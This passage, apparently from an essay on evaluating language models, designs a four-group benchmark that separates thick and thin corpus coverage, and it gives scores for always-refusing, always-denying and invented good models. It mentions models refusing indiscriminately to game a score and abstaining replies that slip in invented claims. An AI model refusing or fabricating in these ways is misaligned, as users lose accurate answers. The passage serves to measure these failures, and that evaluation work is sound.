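| Thin record | 100 questions, answer "too thin to say" | 100 questions, answer "too thin to say" |

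The correct answers have to come from outside the corpus, for example from the telephone survey. In regions that have no benchmarks, someone will have to write the questions first. The developer can call the record thick where the corpus mentions at least 90% of comparable things known to exist and thin where it mentions less than 20%, and leave out everything in between. In the thin groups, the questions should be about things the corpus never mentions.

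Each country should appear equally often in all four groups, so that a model can't succeed by refusing whenever a question mentions Chad. The subjects should also be about as likely to exist as not, because rarity alone can justify answering "no".

Here are the scores of a model that always refuses, one that always denies, and an invented good model:

| | Always refuses | Always denies | Good model |
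|---|---|---|---|
| Thick record, exists | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Thick record, does not exist | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Thin record, exists | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Thin record, does not exist | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| All 400 questions | 50% | 25% | 88% |
| Over-closure | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Under-closure | 100% | 0% | 9% |

The overall score is the least useful row because a model that refuses every question scores 50%. If the test accepted only "yes" and "no", a model that denied everything would score 50% and one that refused everything would score zero, so the test would reward over-closure. A stricter score divides the questions into 100 sets of four, one from each group on the same subject, and counts a set only if all four answers are right. The refusing and denying models then score zero, and the good model scores about 58% if its errors are independent.

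With 100 questions in each group, a model that scores 85% could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 77% to 91%, so a difference of a few points between two models may be chance. The equal group sizes also don't match the real world. Suppose the good model answers "no" for 10 of the 100 thin-record things that exist and 12 of the 100 that don't. In the test, 45% of these denials are wrong. In the survey of southern Chad, 36% of the towns without a mention had a library, and at that rate about 32% of the denials would be wrong. A developer who wants to know how often users will get a wrong answer should reweight the results to match real-world rates.

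Someone also has to read the replies. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies in which models had abstained and found that 17% contained false or invented claims about something related. A reply such as "I can't tell, but the library in the next town opened in 1987" should count as an error if there is no such library.

The two thin groups also provide a check on the developer's measure of coverage. If the record really is too thin, a model can't tell which things exist and should answer "yes" about equally often in both groups. If it instead answers "yes" for 60 of the existing libraries and 3 of the others, it has probably learned about the existing ones from text that the coverage count missed, and the developer should correct the labels instead of training the model to abstain. This check is especially useful for models whose training data outsiders can't inspect. So far, the four-group test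 is an inference from ecology and from the tests that put the evidence in the prompt.
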